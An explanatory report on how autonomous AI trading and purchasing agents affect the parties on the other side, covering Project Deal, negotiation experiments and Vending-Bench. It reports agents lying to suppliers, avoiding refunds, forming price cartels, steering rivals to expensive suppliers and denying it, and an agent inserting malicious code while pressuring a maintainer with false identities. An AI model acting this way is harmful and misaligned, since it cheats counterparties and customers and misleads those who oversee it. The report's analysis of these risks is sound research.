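# Risk from autonomous AI agents in financial transactions

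## Financial agents and the people on the other side

A financial agent is an AI system that plans and carries out payments, trades, purchases or data requests without a person approving each one. It acts for a principal, the person or firm whose money or account it uses. It acts within a mandate, the limits the principal sets on amounts, payees and purposes. A shopper might tell an agent to buy a bicycle for under $500, an investor might leave one trading overnight, and a company might let one buy database queries as needed. The parties on the other side of these transactions would be a bicycle shop, a stranger selling shares and a firm that runs a database.

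Much AI safety research examines whether an agent does what its principal wants, which is a separate matter from how the other side fares. An agent can serve its principal perfectly and still cheat a supplier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes the related point that aligning an agent with its user does not assure anyone else that a human will be held accountable for an illegal act the user ordered. Similarly, decision quality measures only how well an agent's choices serve its principal's goal, so it can improve while the people the agent deals with do worse or better.

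### Where the boundary lies

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce run by agents, defines an agent strictly. The agent runs on one or more large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots) and must meet four conditions. It holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions itself, does so without human approval of each transaction, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges, payment networks and other agents. These conditions exclude much familiar software. A program that sells whenever a share falls below $50 doesn't qualify because it follows a fixed rule and plans nothing. A chatbot that recommends a fund but cannot buy it is an adviser. A tool that drafts an order and waits for its user to approve it is what *SoK* calls a co-pilot.

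*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) draws a similar boundary, based on obligations. Software crosses it once it can create or discharge an obligation, for instance by paying for data, routing an order or signing a transaction. An assistant that only explains a risk report does not cross it.

Both definitions are slightly too narrow for studying what happens to other people. An agent can burden or expose someone just by reading data, with no payment involved. Some programs that trade or set prices also contain no language model, and instead learn by trial and error to maximise a stated objective such as profit. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) counts both these programs and those built on language models as AI agents when they act with delegated authority, because he uses the term to describe a role.

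Changing a single setting can also move the boundary. Mao and colleagues grade autonomy from level 0, where the software only advises, to level 3, where it runs a portfolio under broad goals and no human oversees individual transactions. At the levels in between, humans approve exceptions or periodically review the agent's work. In April 2026, Gong expected in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the cautious end of this range would prevail in the near term, with agents working as supervised co-pilots and tightly constrained execution modules. Five months later, a large brokerage let its customers choose how much autonomy to give their agents.

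### What agents do now

That brokerage was Robinhood, an American firm that began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its platform in May 2026. On September 29 it announced agents built into its app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, estimated that Robinhood had roughly 29 million customers and described a demonstration in which a user names an agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and types instructions as simple as an order for $200 of Ford stock. Robinhood also plans to let the agent repeat a strategy around the clock.

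Robinhood (2026) reported that, by the time of the announcement, customers had opened over 150,000 accounts for agents, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts describes the second number as transactions, but Robinhood's wording covers any use of a tool, and the tools include dozens of sources of market data. That is about 200 uses per account per day, most of them presumably look-ups. Not every customer of the built-in service will have a financial agent in the strict sense, because Robinhood requires manual approval of each trade by default, and a customer who keeps that setting has a co-pilot. Other firms, including eToro, Public and the crypto exchange Coinbase, also let customers connect their own agents.

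Payments are harder to measure. The trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) that Mastercard had made deals it hopes will broaden access to buying by agents. Some agents already use cryptocurrency to buy digital services in amounts too small for card processing to be economical, although PYMNTS warns in *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto's Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) that headline payment counts are a poor guide to how much of this commerce is autonomous. One method is x402, started by Coinbase, in which a server answers a request with a notice that payment is due and machine-readable instructions for paying, and the agent pays and repeats the request. As of early 2026, Mao and colleagues found x402 in early use, judged the Machine Payments Protocol of Stripe and Tempo the most operationally mature of its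 kind, and classed several others as drafts or proposals. They also cite a count of over $3 million in transactions between agents on one platform, Virtuals, without escrow to hold the buyer's money until the work was delivered. The count is unaudited, and the people who published it were proposing a standard to address the lack of escrow.

Robinhood lists eleven companies, including Nasdaq, that sell or will sell data and tools to its customers' agents, mostly for $10 a month. PYMNTS's *PayPal Tracks $53 Billion in Treasury Cash With an AI Agent* (2026) describes a system that helps PayPal's employees analyse cash positions and currency risks through a chat window. An agent that only informs the people who move the money is advisory under Mao and colleagues' distinction, but it still requests data, and other people may depend on its answers.

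### Two kinds of counterparty

People on the other side deal with an agent in two capacities, neither of which has a settled name. One is the transactional counterparty, a working term for whoever is on the other side of the agent's payment, trade or contract, such as a restaurant that holds a table for a reservation agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) uses reservation bots to show how exposed such a party can be. In an ordinary online sale, a financial institution vouches for the buyer's ability to pay. Without such a guarantor, a restaurant left with an empty table could pursue only the agent's developer, if it could identify them.

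An informational counterparty supplies the agent with information, is the subject of that information, or relies on information the agent provides. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a hypothetical case, involving no sale, in which a misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's data service and slows it for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it.

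The same firm can be both a listener and a seller. Suppose an agent falsely tells a wholesaler that a rival has offered a lower price, and the wholesaler cuts its own price in response. The agent has deceived the wholesaler, which then earns less from the sale.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a related distinction between two kinds of externality, meaning an effect on someone who had no part in the decision. An externality of inference occurs when what a system learns about one person changes another person's position, and an externality of action occurs when an agent's order alters a vendor's books or a rival's revenue. The rival may never deal with the agent, and people in that position have little recourse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but rarely found any notice to those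 people or any way for them to challenge what the agent had done.

### Losing out and being wronged

A counterparty who does worse because of an agent has not necessarily been wronged. When an agent outbids a family for a flat, the family loses the flat and the seller gets a better price, but nobody has taken anything the family had a right to. If the agent instead tells the family that the flat has already sold, then buys it cheaply the next day, the family loses it because of a lie. An agent can also lie without causing a loss, for example by inventing a rival offer when the seller had already decided to accept the agent's price.

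Measuring a counterparty's loss, whether or not there was a wrong, requires a baseline for what would have happened otherwise, which might be a deal with a human buyer, a deal with a weaker agent, or no deal. Lawful losses still belong in a risk assessment. Losing one auction is a normal market outcome, but agents that win slightly better terms in millions of transactions can move a great deal of money from one group to another without breaking any rules.

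### Four ways that better decisions reach the other side

An agent that makes better decisions may make fewer errors, complete more deals, leave the counterparty a smaller share of the surplus, or break rules more effectively. The surplus is the total gain from a deal. If a seller would accept as little as $60 for a chair and a buyer would pay up to $100, the surplus is $40, and the price divides it between them.

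Errors create work and sometimes losses for other people, and an agent's errors repeat. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that a clerk who misreads a page sends one bad order, while an agent keeps sending bad orders until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. The paper measures expected harm as the product of four terms: the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and how far the failure spreads before anyone checks. Better decisions lower the probability of failure, but a principal who trusts the agent more may also give it more authority and check it less often, which raises the expected harm again.

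Some counterparties, however, make money from people's errors. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, mentions phone contracts, where many customers pick a plan that does not suit their usage and the provider profits from the mismatch. An agent that picks well takes that income away from the provider, but few people would call the loss harm.

Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents will sharply cut transaction costs, the expense of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. People would then attempt deals they would otherwise have skipped, and both sides of a voluntary deal ordinarily expect to gain from it. But agents also make it easy to send offers in bulk. Employers who receive large numbers of AI-written job applications pay more to screen them and find it harder to pick the right candidate.

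*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studied how the surplus is divided when buyers' and sellers' agents negotiate in simulated consumer markets. It found that users with less capable agents face significant financial losses against stronger ones. Patience may be part of the advantage. People hurry negotiations because their time is valuable, but Shahidi and colleagues note that an agent can start months earlier, bargain with many sellers at once and hold out for longer.

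Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, apply to AI agents an old result about delegation, that a principal often does better by sending a negotiator who is less eager for agreement than the principal is. Principals have limited ability to change a human negotiator's preferences, but could in theory choose an AI agent's preferences freely. If both sides choose stubborn agents, deals that would have benefited both fall through, so agents that are better for each principal individually could lead to fewer deals overall.

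Rule-breaking is different because the other side does not benefit from an agent's skill at it. An agent told to make money may find that lying, fixing prices or trading on confidential information helps it do so, and a more capable agent may do these things more successfully. Brunnermeier describes an August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute on an evaluation of agents with their makers' cyber safeguards switched off. Ten of the 122 runs included unauthorised steps, 19 in total. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into an open-source software project and invented false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The setting was not financial, and the missing safeguards make the evaluation a poor guide to how often agents do such things in ordinary use, but it does show an agent trying to exploit the trust of someone outside the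 task. Outsiders can also use an agent for their own purposes through prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent will read and treat as an instruction.

### More deals on worse terms

When an agent completes more deals but takes a larger share of the surplus from each, the counterparty may end up better or worse off. For the chair with the $40 surplus, suppose a weak buying agent closes 50% of possible deals and leaves the seller 50% of the surplus, while a strong one closes 80% and leaves the seller 30%. These success rates are invented.

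| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible deals closed | 50% | 80% |
| Seller's share of the surplus | 50% | 30% |
| Seller's gain when a deal closes | $20.00 | $12.00 |
| Seller's expected gain per possible deal | $10.00 | $9.60 |
| Buyer's expected gain per possible deal | $10.00 | $22.40 |
| Total expected surplus | $20.00 | $32.00 |

Total expected surplus rises by $12, but the buyer gains $12.40, so the seller loses 40 cents. The seller would break even at the share *c* where 0.8 × *c* × $40 = $10, which is 31.25%.

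In general, let *p* be the probability that a deal closes, *c* the counterparty's share and *S* the surplus, with subscript 0 for the weak agent and 1 for the strong one. The counterparty expects *pcS*. If the surplus is the same with both agents, the counterparty does at least as well with the strong one when

*p*₁*c*₁ ≥ *p*₀*c*₀, or equivalently *c*₁/*c*₀ ≥ *p*₀/*p*₁.

Here *p*₀/*p*₁ is 0.625, so the seller must keep at least 62.5% of its former share. An agent can close at most 100% of the possible deals, so a share below *p*₀*c*₀, here 25%, leaves the seller worse off however many deals go through.

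A strong agent may find better matches and so enlarge the surplus. The condition then becomes *p*₁*c*₁*S*₁ ≥ *p*₀*c*₀*S*₀, and a seller with a 30% share breaks even once the surplus reaches about $41.67. But if longer haggling costs the seller an extra $1 per possible deal, the break-even share rises from 31.25% to about 34.4%.

The average also doesn't show which sellers lose. Suppose that, for every hundred sellers, the strong agent closes all fifty deals the weak one would have closed, plus thirty more. The fifty sellers who would have sold anyway get $12 instead of $20, so they lose $8 each, or $400 in total. The thirty new sellers gain $12 each, or $360 in total, and the other twenty see no change. The net loss is $40, an average of 40 cents per seller.

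### Trades with no surplus, and traders who know more

Selling the chair creates a surplus because the buyer values it more than the seller does. Many short-term trades create no surplus. If two traders differ only in their guess about a share's price at the end of the day, the share is worth the same to both, and before fees one trader's gain is the other's loss. *S* is then zero, so making more deals doesn't compensate anyone. Other trades do create value. An airline that fixes its fuel price in advance, or a pensioner who sells shares to pay a bill, has a reason to trade besides a view on the price, and may accept terms that a speculator would refuse. More accurate prices can also help people outside the trade who use them to decide where to invest.

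Those who trade for such reasons still lose money when the other party knows more than they do, a problem economists call adverse selection. A dealer might offer a share at $101 when it is equally likely to be worth $105 or $95. The dealer makes $1 on average from each sale to a buyer who knows only those odds. A better-informed buyer takes the offer only when the share is worth $105, so each of those sales loses the dealer $4. Once informed buyers account for more than one sale in five, the dealer loses money at $101 and has to charge more, which passes the loss on to uninformed buyers. Adverse selection can also make a market collapse. In George Akerlof's account of used cars, buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars then withdraw, which lowers the average quality and the price buyers will offer, and the cycle repeats.

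Brunnermeier argues that AI traders could make this worse. Prices ordinarily reveal some of what informed traders know, which narrows their advantage. But other people can learn from prices only if they understand how information gets into them, and they may not when agents act on reasoning that no human can follow. Brunnermeier calls this asymmetric understanding, and expects that it would make traders leave sooner and markets break down faster. Less well-equipped traders would withdraw or move to venues that exclude AI. He presents this as an extreme scenario worth preparing for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh its risks.

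## Anthropic's office market, where stronger agents got better prices

For one week in December 2025, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models bought and sold the belongings of the company's employees. *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic's account of the market, published the following April, is unusual in research on bargaining agents because the goods were real and their owners wanted to sell them. Anthropic also varied which model represented each participant, without telling the participants, so the prices show how much a stronger agent gained for the person it represented and how much it cost the person on the other side.

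### How the market worked

Sixty-nine Anthropic employees in San Francisco volunteered to have AI agents trade for them. Each had a budget of $100, which Anthropic later paid as a gift card, adjusted for what they bought and sold. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and what negotiating style their agent should use. Anthropic turned the answers into standing instructions for each person's agent and put the agents in a company Slack channel. A program chose agents at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in once trading began, even to approve a purchase.

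Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only the deals made in one of the all-Opus copies were real. Participants learned which copy it was after filling in a survey about all four, and then met to hand over the goods.

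In the copy of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listings, for a total of just over $4,000. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another employee's agent, which had permission to buy itself a present, chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3.

### Prices for the same item

In the mixed markets, Opus users completed 2.07 more deals each than Haiku users. That is a large difference, since 186 deals with two parties each average about 5.4 per person. The estimate compares participants with themselves across the two mixed markets, so Opus users owning better things can't explain it. The advantage is less certain for sales alone. An item was about seven percentage points more likely to sell if an Opus agent offered it, but a gap that large would occur by chance nearly 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off.

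Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. Each item had the same owner both times, but the buyer may have differed. A broader estimate uses 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets and separates the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each effect is at least a fifth of the $12 median price.

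Neither comparison controls for who dealt with whom. Anthropic points out that if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the estimates might overstate their effect on price. Whether an agent finds a better match or bargains harder matters to the other side, because an agent that finds the person who most wants a bicycle has not pressured anyone into a worse deal. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus, which asked $60 and then had several bidders, and for $35 through Haiku, which asked $40 and let a buyer talk it down. Competition among buyers explains part of that gap. A broken folding bike is a better comparison because the seller and buyer were the same both times, and it sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

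Another of Anthropic's comparisons doesn't hold the item constant. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, which would suggest that having the weaker agent cost buyers $5.55. But the study's appendix also gives an average of $18.84 for Haiku sellers dealing with Opus buyers. By the same reasoning, Haiku would be a slightly better seller than Opus, which the same-item results contradict. The pairings probably traded different goods, so the $2.68 and $2.45 are better guides.

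### Whose loss it is

A Haiku user may get a bad price because their own agent bargained badly or because the other agent bargained well. The first harm is the difference between the user's price and what a better agent would have negotiated for them in the same deal, while the second is the difference between the user's price and what their own agent would have negotiated in that deal against a weaker agent. Anthropic's estimates allow both comparisons if the effects of the two agents simply add up.

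| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Price, compared with two Haiku agents |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | the same |
| Opus | Haiku | $2.68 higher |
| Haiku | Opus | $2.45 lower |
| Opus | Opus | $0.23 higher |

Sellers who use Haiku get $2.68 less per item than they would with Opus, and they could avoid that loss by switching agents. Sellers also get $2.45 less when the buyer switches from Haiku to Opus, even if they use Opus themselves. They can't prevent this second loss because the buyer makes that choice, and using a better agent themselves only offsets it.

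### What the participants noticed

The survey asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction, rated on another seven-point scale, was about a fifth of a point higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked what they had bought and sold with Opus higher, and 11 preferred the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people represented by weaker agents might not realise they are worse off.

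The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. A split of 17 to 11 could be chance, or it could reflect a real preference for Opus that a sample of 28 people is too small to confirm. If the ends of the fairness scale stood for buyer and seller, the ratings of people who felt cheated in each role would also have cancelled out in the average. Still, these participants saw the results of all four markets, which ordinary customers would not. Someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 would normally never learn that a different agent could have got $65. Without that comparison, customers have little reason to complain, so a marketplace that relied on complaints or satisfaction scores would miss most of these losses.

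Participants also could not make up for a weaker agent by telling it to bargain hard. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in the interview. After Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the difference fell to about $1, which was not statistically significant. These sellers' items were not significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who asked for hard bargaining didn't pay less.

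### What a group of colleagues can show

The models were assigned at random, so the differences between Opus and Haiku are good evidence about these people in this market. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the gap elsewhere. The participants were Anthropic employees who had volunteered, were spending the company's money, and were trading with colleagues they would see the next day. One told Claude that he wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler." A business that buys from thousands of strangers has more reason to bargain hard.

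There may also be no room to negotiate. The trade publication Practical Ecommerce doubts that online sellers with better agents would earn significantly more, citing fixed prices. If a shop charges everyone the same price, a buyer's agent can only choose where to shop. The office market result applies most directly to markets where people already haggle, such as second-hand goods and contracts between businesses.

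### Weaker agents in simulated markets

*The Automated but Risky Game*, the 2025 study of simulated consumer markets, tested more models than Anthropic did, but involved no real goods or owners. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family took turns as buyer and seller against each other and against copies of themselves. They haggled over 50 products for up to 30 rounds. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% above the retail price down to 20% below the wholesale price, an amount no sensible seller should accept.

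To measure how much a weaker agent loses, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that all seven pairings of models had completed, which kept the products and budgets the same. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, negotiating with itself. Weaker buyers paid it about 1% to 2% more than the baseline price. Weaker sellers did much worse, taking in 9.5% less on average, and GPT-3.5 took in 14.1% less. These are percentages of the price, so sellers lose a larger share of their profit. A seller with costs of $80 who gets $90.50 instead of $100 loses almost half the profit.

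Some agents also broke their mandates. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model in the main comparison, agreed to pay more than its principal's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 2.2% and 0.7%. Some buyers paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget when asked. The counterparty gained from each of these errors.

Anthropic compared two models from one family, and a larger experiment suggests that this matters. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product negotiated the quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The models included two from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus.

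| | GPT-5-mini selling | GPT-5.2 selling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini buying | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 buying | 52.3% | 37.9% |

When the seller is upgraded from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, a GPT-5-mini buyer loses 6.7 points and a GPT-5.2 buyer loses 14.4. When the buyer is upgraded instead, a GPT-5-mini seller loses 10.4 points and a GPT-5.2 seller loses 2.7. Every mixed pair reached a deal, and their contracts were about as efficient as those between identical agents, so the stronger agent gained at the other side's expense. GPT-5.2 earned $931 selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. Both agents change between those two cases, so the difference in earnings combines the benefit of a better seller with the benefit of a worse buyer.

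The pattern didn't hold between models from different companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's top model in the experiment, reached contracts with itself that were as efficient as GPT-5.2's. But as a seller, it kept only 33.6% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 21.0% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A model can evidently be good at finding an efficient contract and bad at securing a share of the surplus, so a general capability ranking won't reliably predict which agent will get the worse deal.

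Instructions mattered more in Liang and Xu's experiment than in Anthropic's office. They told both agents how quickly delay would reduce the value of a deal to each side. When the GPT-5 models were paired, the buyer got about 67% of the surplus if it was the patient one and about 26% if the seller was. Telling an agent that it could wait changed how the surplus was split, unlike telling it to sound tough. A principal loses nothing by exaggerating its agent's patience, and the other side has no easy way to check.

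### What the agents know about each other

Price may also depend on what agents know about each other, as with the buyers that gave away their budgets. A buying agent needs to know the most its principal would pay, but a seller that learns this number knows how much to ask. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied what agents knew about each other while keeping the rules and the models fixed. It tested ten models, mostly against copies of themselves. At the lowest level of disclosure, agents knew only their own values or costs. At the coarse level, they also learned something general, such as whether any price would suit both sides. Under full disclosure, they saw the other side's exact numbers.

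The researchers scored bargains over a single good by how evenly the two sides divided the surplus, with 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal. If the seller's share is *s*, the score is 4*s*(1 − *s*). With four messages allowed, moving from coarse to full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93.3%, but the average score among its agreements fell from 0.84, equivalent to a 70–30 split, to 0.24, roughly 94–6. If every agreement had the average score, the disadvantaged side's expected share of the surplus per negotiation would fall from 21% to about 6%, despite the extra deals. With six messages, by contrast, the same change in disclosure raised GPT-6 Sol's overall score from 0.71 to 0.83.

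When two agents swapped several units of two goods, exact knowledge sometimes reduced their combined gains. GPT-6 Sol's combined gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%. In markets that gave one agent more opportunity to profit at the other's expense, that agent gained 11.1 percentage points and the other lost 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5's combined gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, and both of its agents gained. With ten goods instead of two, exact knowledge helped nine of the ten models, presumably because good swaps were harder to find without it.

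Auctions showed the largest losses. Three buyers and three sellers each named one price simultaneously, and a pair traded only if the bid was at least the asking price. When the agents knew everyone's exact values and costs, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less, so many worthwhile trades failed. Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the possible gains under coarse disclosure and 64.1% under full disclosure, while Sonnet 5 fell only from 93.6% to 92.0%. Hadfield and Koh had warned that stubborn agents could prevent deals that would benefit both sides. In these auctions, the agents' own principals lost money, as did the other principals.

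Erdogan and colleagues also paired different models, which is closer to an open market. In auctions, all six combinations did worse under full disclosure, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. These were short games with known values, and the researchers chose the markets to bring out particular effects, so the percentages don't predict results in real trading.

Better information doesn't always help the agent that has it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested negotiations in which only one side knew the facts and found that the uninformed side did better with all five models, the reverse of what bargaining theory predicts. When only the seller was informed, Claude Opus 4.7 buyers beat Opus 4.7 sellers by 0.41 on a normalised scale, and when only the buyer was informed, the sellers won by 0.29. A person facing a better-informed agent may therefore have less to fear than theory suggests, at least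 until someone trains agents to use what they know.

### Whether more deals make up for worse prices

In the chair example, extra deals nearly made up for the seller's smaller share of each one. That can only happen if the weaker agent was missing many possible deals.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) simulates a year in which agents run a business and bargain with suppliers. Every model, including the weaker ones, settled at least 96% of the sessions it concluded with honest suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 captured 81.1% of the bargaining range, leaving the supplier 18.9%, while Kimi K2.6 captured 59.6%, leaving the supplier 40.4%. For suppliers to gain as much from Opus as from Kimi, Opus would have to close more than twice as many deals, which is impossible when Kimi already closes nearly all of them. The settlement rate excludes the 10.9% of sessions that a model opened mid-year and never returned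 to, but these are far too few to change the result.

Even a large increase in deals may not make up for buyers getting a smaller share of each one. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to sell. The model's deal rate rose from 35.5% to 82.8%, it stopped selling below cost, and its share of the surplus rose from about 5% to 70%. If those shares are averages over completed deals, buyers' share of the available surplus per negotiation fell from about 34% to about 25%. If they are averages over all negotiations, buyers lost even more.

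Some counterparties do gain from facing a stronger agent. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer of the same size and tested it against sellers who would barely lower their prices. GPT-5.4 closed 6.6% of those deals, and the trained agent closed 40.0%. The trained agent also got better prices, taking 13.3% of the surplus on the deals it closed against 3.4% for GPT-5.4, but most of the surplus still went to the seller. Because the trained agent closed more deals, the stubborn seller's expected share of the surplus per negotiation rose from about 6% against GPT-5.4 to about 35% against the trained agent.

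Project Deal doesn't settle which pattern held in the office, because an Opus user's two extra deals may have replaced deals that a Haiku user would have made. If stronger agents created new trade, the all-Opus markets should have had more deals than the mixed ones. The appendix lists 364 deals in the two mixed markets, an average of 182 each. The other 418 of the 782 deals were in the all-Opus markets, with 186 in the one that counted and 232 in the other. The all-Opus markets averaged 27 more deals than the mixed ones, but they differed from each other by 46, so the totals can't show whether stronger agents created new trade.

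### Whether equal access would close the gap

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two ways to reduce the inequality between people with stronger and weaker agents. One is to provide a baseline service for everyone, and the other is to use credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar capability. The paper predicts no easy solution. It leaves open whether this inequality would be worse than existing kinds, and argues that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users.

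Project Deal offers some support for equal access, since the price between two Opus agents was only 23 cents higher than the price between two Haiku agents. But everyone in that market had exactly one agent. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) lists differences in the quality and number of agents alongside unequal access to them. Guaranteeing everyone one agent would leave those differences in place, so a landlord could still run a hundred agents against a tenant's one.

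A baseline service would also offer a model that everyone else can use, and a firm with enough at stake can train a better one. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* trained a modest-sized model that outperformed GPT-5.4 against the stubborn sellers. A merchant that negotiates millions of sales can spread the cost of such training across them, but a customer buying one sofa can't.

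Even identical agents can divide a surplus unevenly. When copies of Grok 4.7 bargained with full information and up to six messages, Erdogan and colleagues found that the seller kept 98.7% of the surplus if it made the first offer and 17.4% if the buyer did. A platform that decides which side makes the first offer could therefore shift most of the surplus from one side to the other, even when both use the same model.

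## Profit and deception in a simulated vending business

An agent can get a lower price by bargaining patiently or by lying about what another supplier charges, and the price alone doesn't show which it did. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, can often tell because it reads the agents' emails, notes and reasoning. In one of its tests, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Several of the models it tested in 2026 lied to suppliers, withheld refunds from customers or fixed prices with rivals, but the worst offenders did not always make the most money.

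### How the test works

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for wholesalers online, negotiates and orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent misses this payment more than ten days in a row. Otherwise the score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five or six runs.

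Everyone the agent deals with is simulated. Some suppliers are dishonest and quote unreasonable prices, or make an attractive offer and then substitute a worse one. Honest suppliers still try to get as much as they can, and even a trusted supplier may go out of business. Customers can demand refunds at any time.

The agent's standing instructions include the sentence "Your primary goal is to maximize profits and your bank account balance" and a statement that only its final balance will count in the evaluation. A refund to a customer therefore lowers the score, and a discount from a supplier raises it, regardless of how the agent obtained the discount.

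A second version, the Arena, places several agents' machines at the same location. Each agent gets its own score, but the rivals can email each other, trade inventory and cooperate. They can also form a cartel, an agreement among sellers to keep prices up.

Andon Labs built the first version of the test to find out whether models could stay coherent over a long task, not to measure honesty. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), which introduced it, reports that every model lost coherence in some runs. The paper also treats the test as a measure of the ability to acquire capital, which many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require. Anthropic and Andon Labs later put Claude in charge of a small real shop in Anthropic's office. It lost money, and people talked it into selling goods well below cost, according to *Project Vend* (learn-anthropic.pages.dev).

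Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* still describes the current version as a test of reliability over long periods. An agent's balance doesn't show how it earned the money, so the evidence of lying comes from transcripts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) explains that models often misremember prices, so the company counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in its context window (the text a model can take into account at once) or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up deliberately. This rule probably misses some lies, since an agent might invent a number without saying so in its reasoning.

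### Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, finished with about $8,017 on average, compared with about $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as Inc. reported. Opus 4.6 made some of that money by lying to suppliers. According to Claude World, it told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month and bought from nobody else. The supplier cut its price by 40%, but Opus 4.6 had bought from competitors and placed only one more order with that supplier. Ordinary haggling might have won part of the discount, but the supplier set its price in the false belief that Opus 4.6 was a large, exclusive customer.

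Customers lost money as well. Opus 4.6 offered one of them a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered. Its end-of-year review listed "refund avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

In the Arena, Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reports that it also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later. The news article *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reports that the model raised its KitKat price by 75% when a rival ran short. This was ruthless but not dishonest, because sellers commonly charge more when a competitor runs out. By contrast, the cartel made customers pay a price that the sellers had agreed to keep high, and competitors that followed the model's advice on suppliers overpaid because they had trusted it.

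Opus 4.7 raised the average balance to $10,937 and behaved in much the same way. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists forming price cartels, lying about having paid refunds, and using control over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices. It attributes this kind of conduct to Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged only $7,524 when it ran a machine alone, but it beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena. A summary of a podcast interview with Andon Labs' founders describes GPT-5.5's tactics as clean (dataqbs, 2026). Andon Labs' own posts support that description, since the company found that the prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were true.

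### Opus 4.8 stopped lying and lost money

Andon Labs tested Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and found no instance of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in the earlier Claude models. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less often. After joining one, it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also repeatedly threatened rivals with a price war if they sold below the agreed price.

Opus 4.8 made much less money than Opus 4.7, which talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, where customers almost always chose the cheapest option, it priced Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped.

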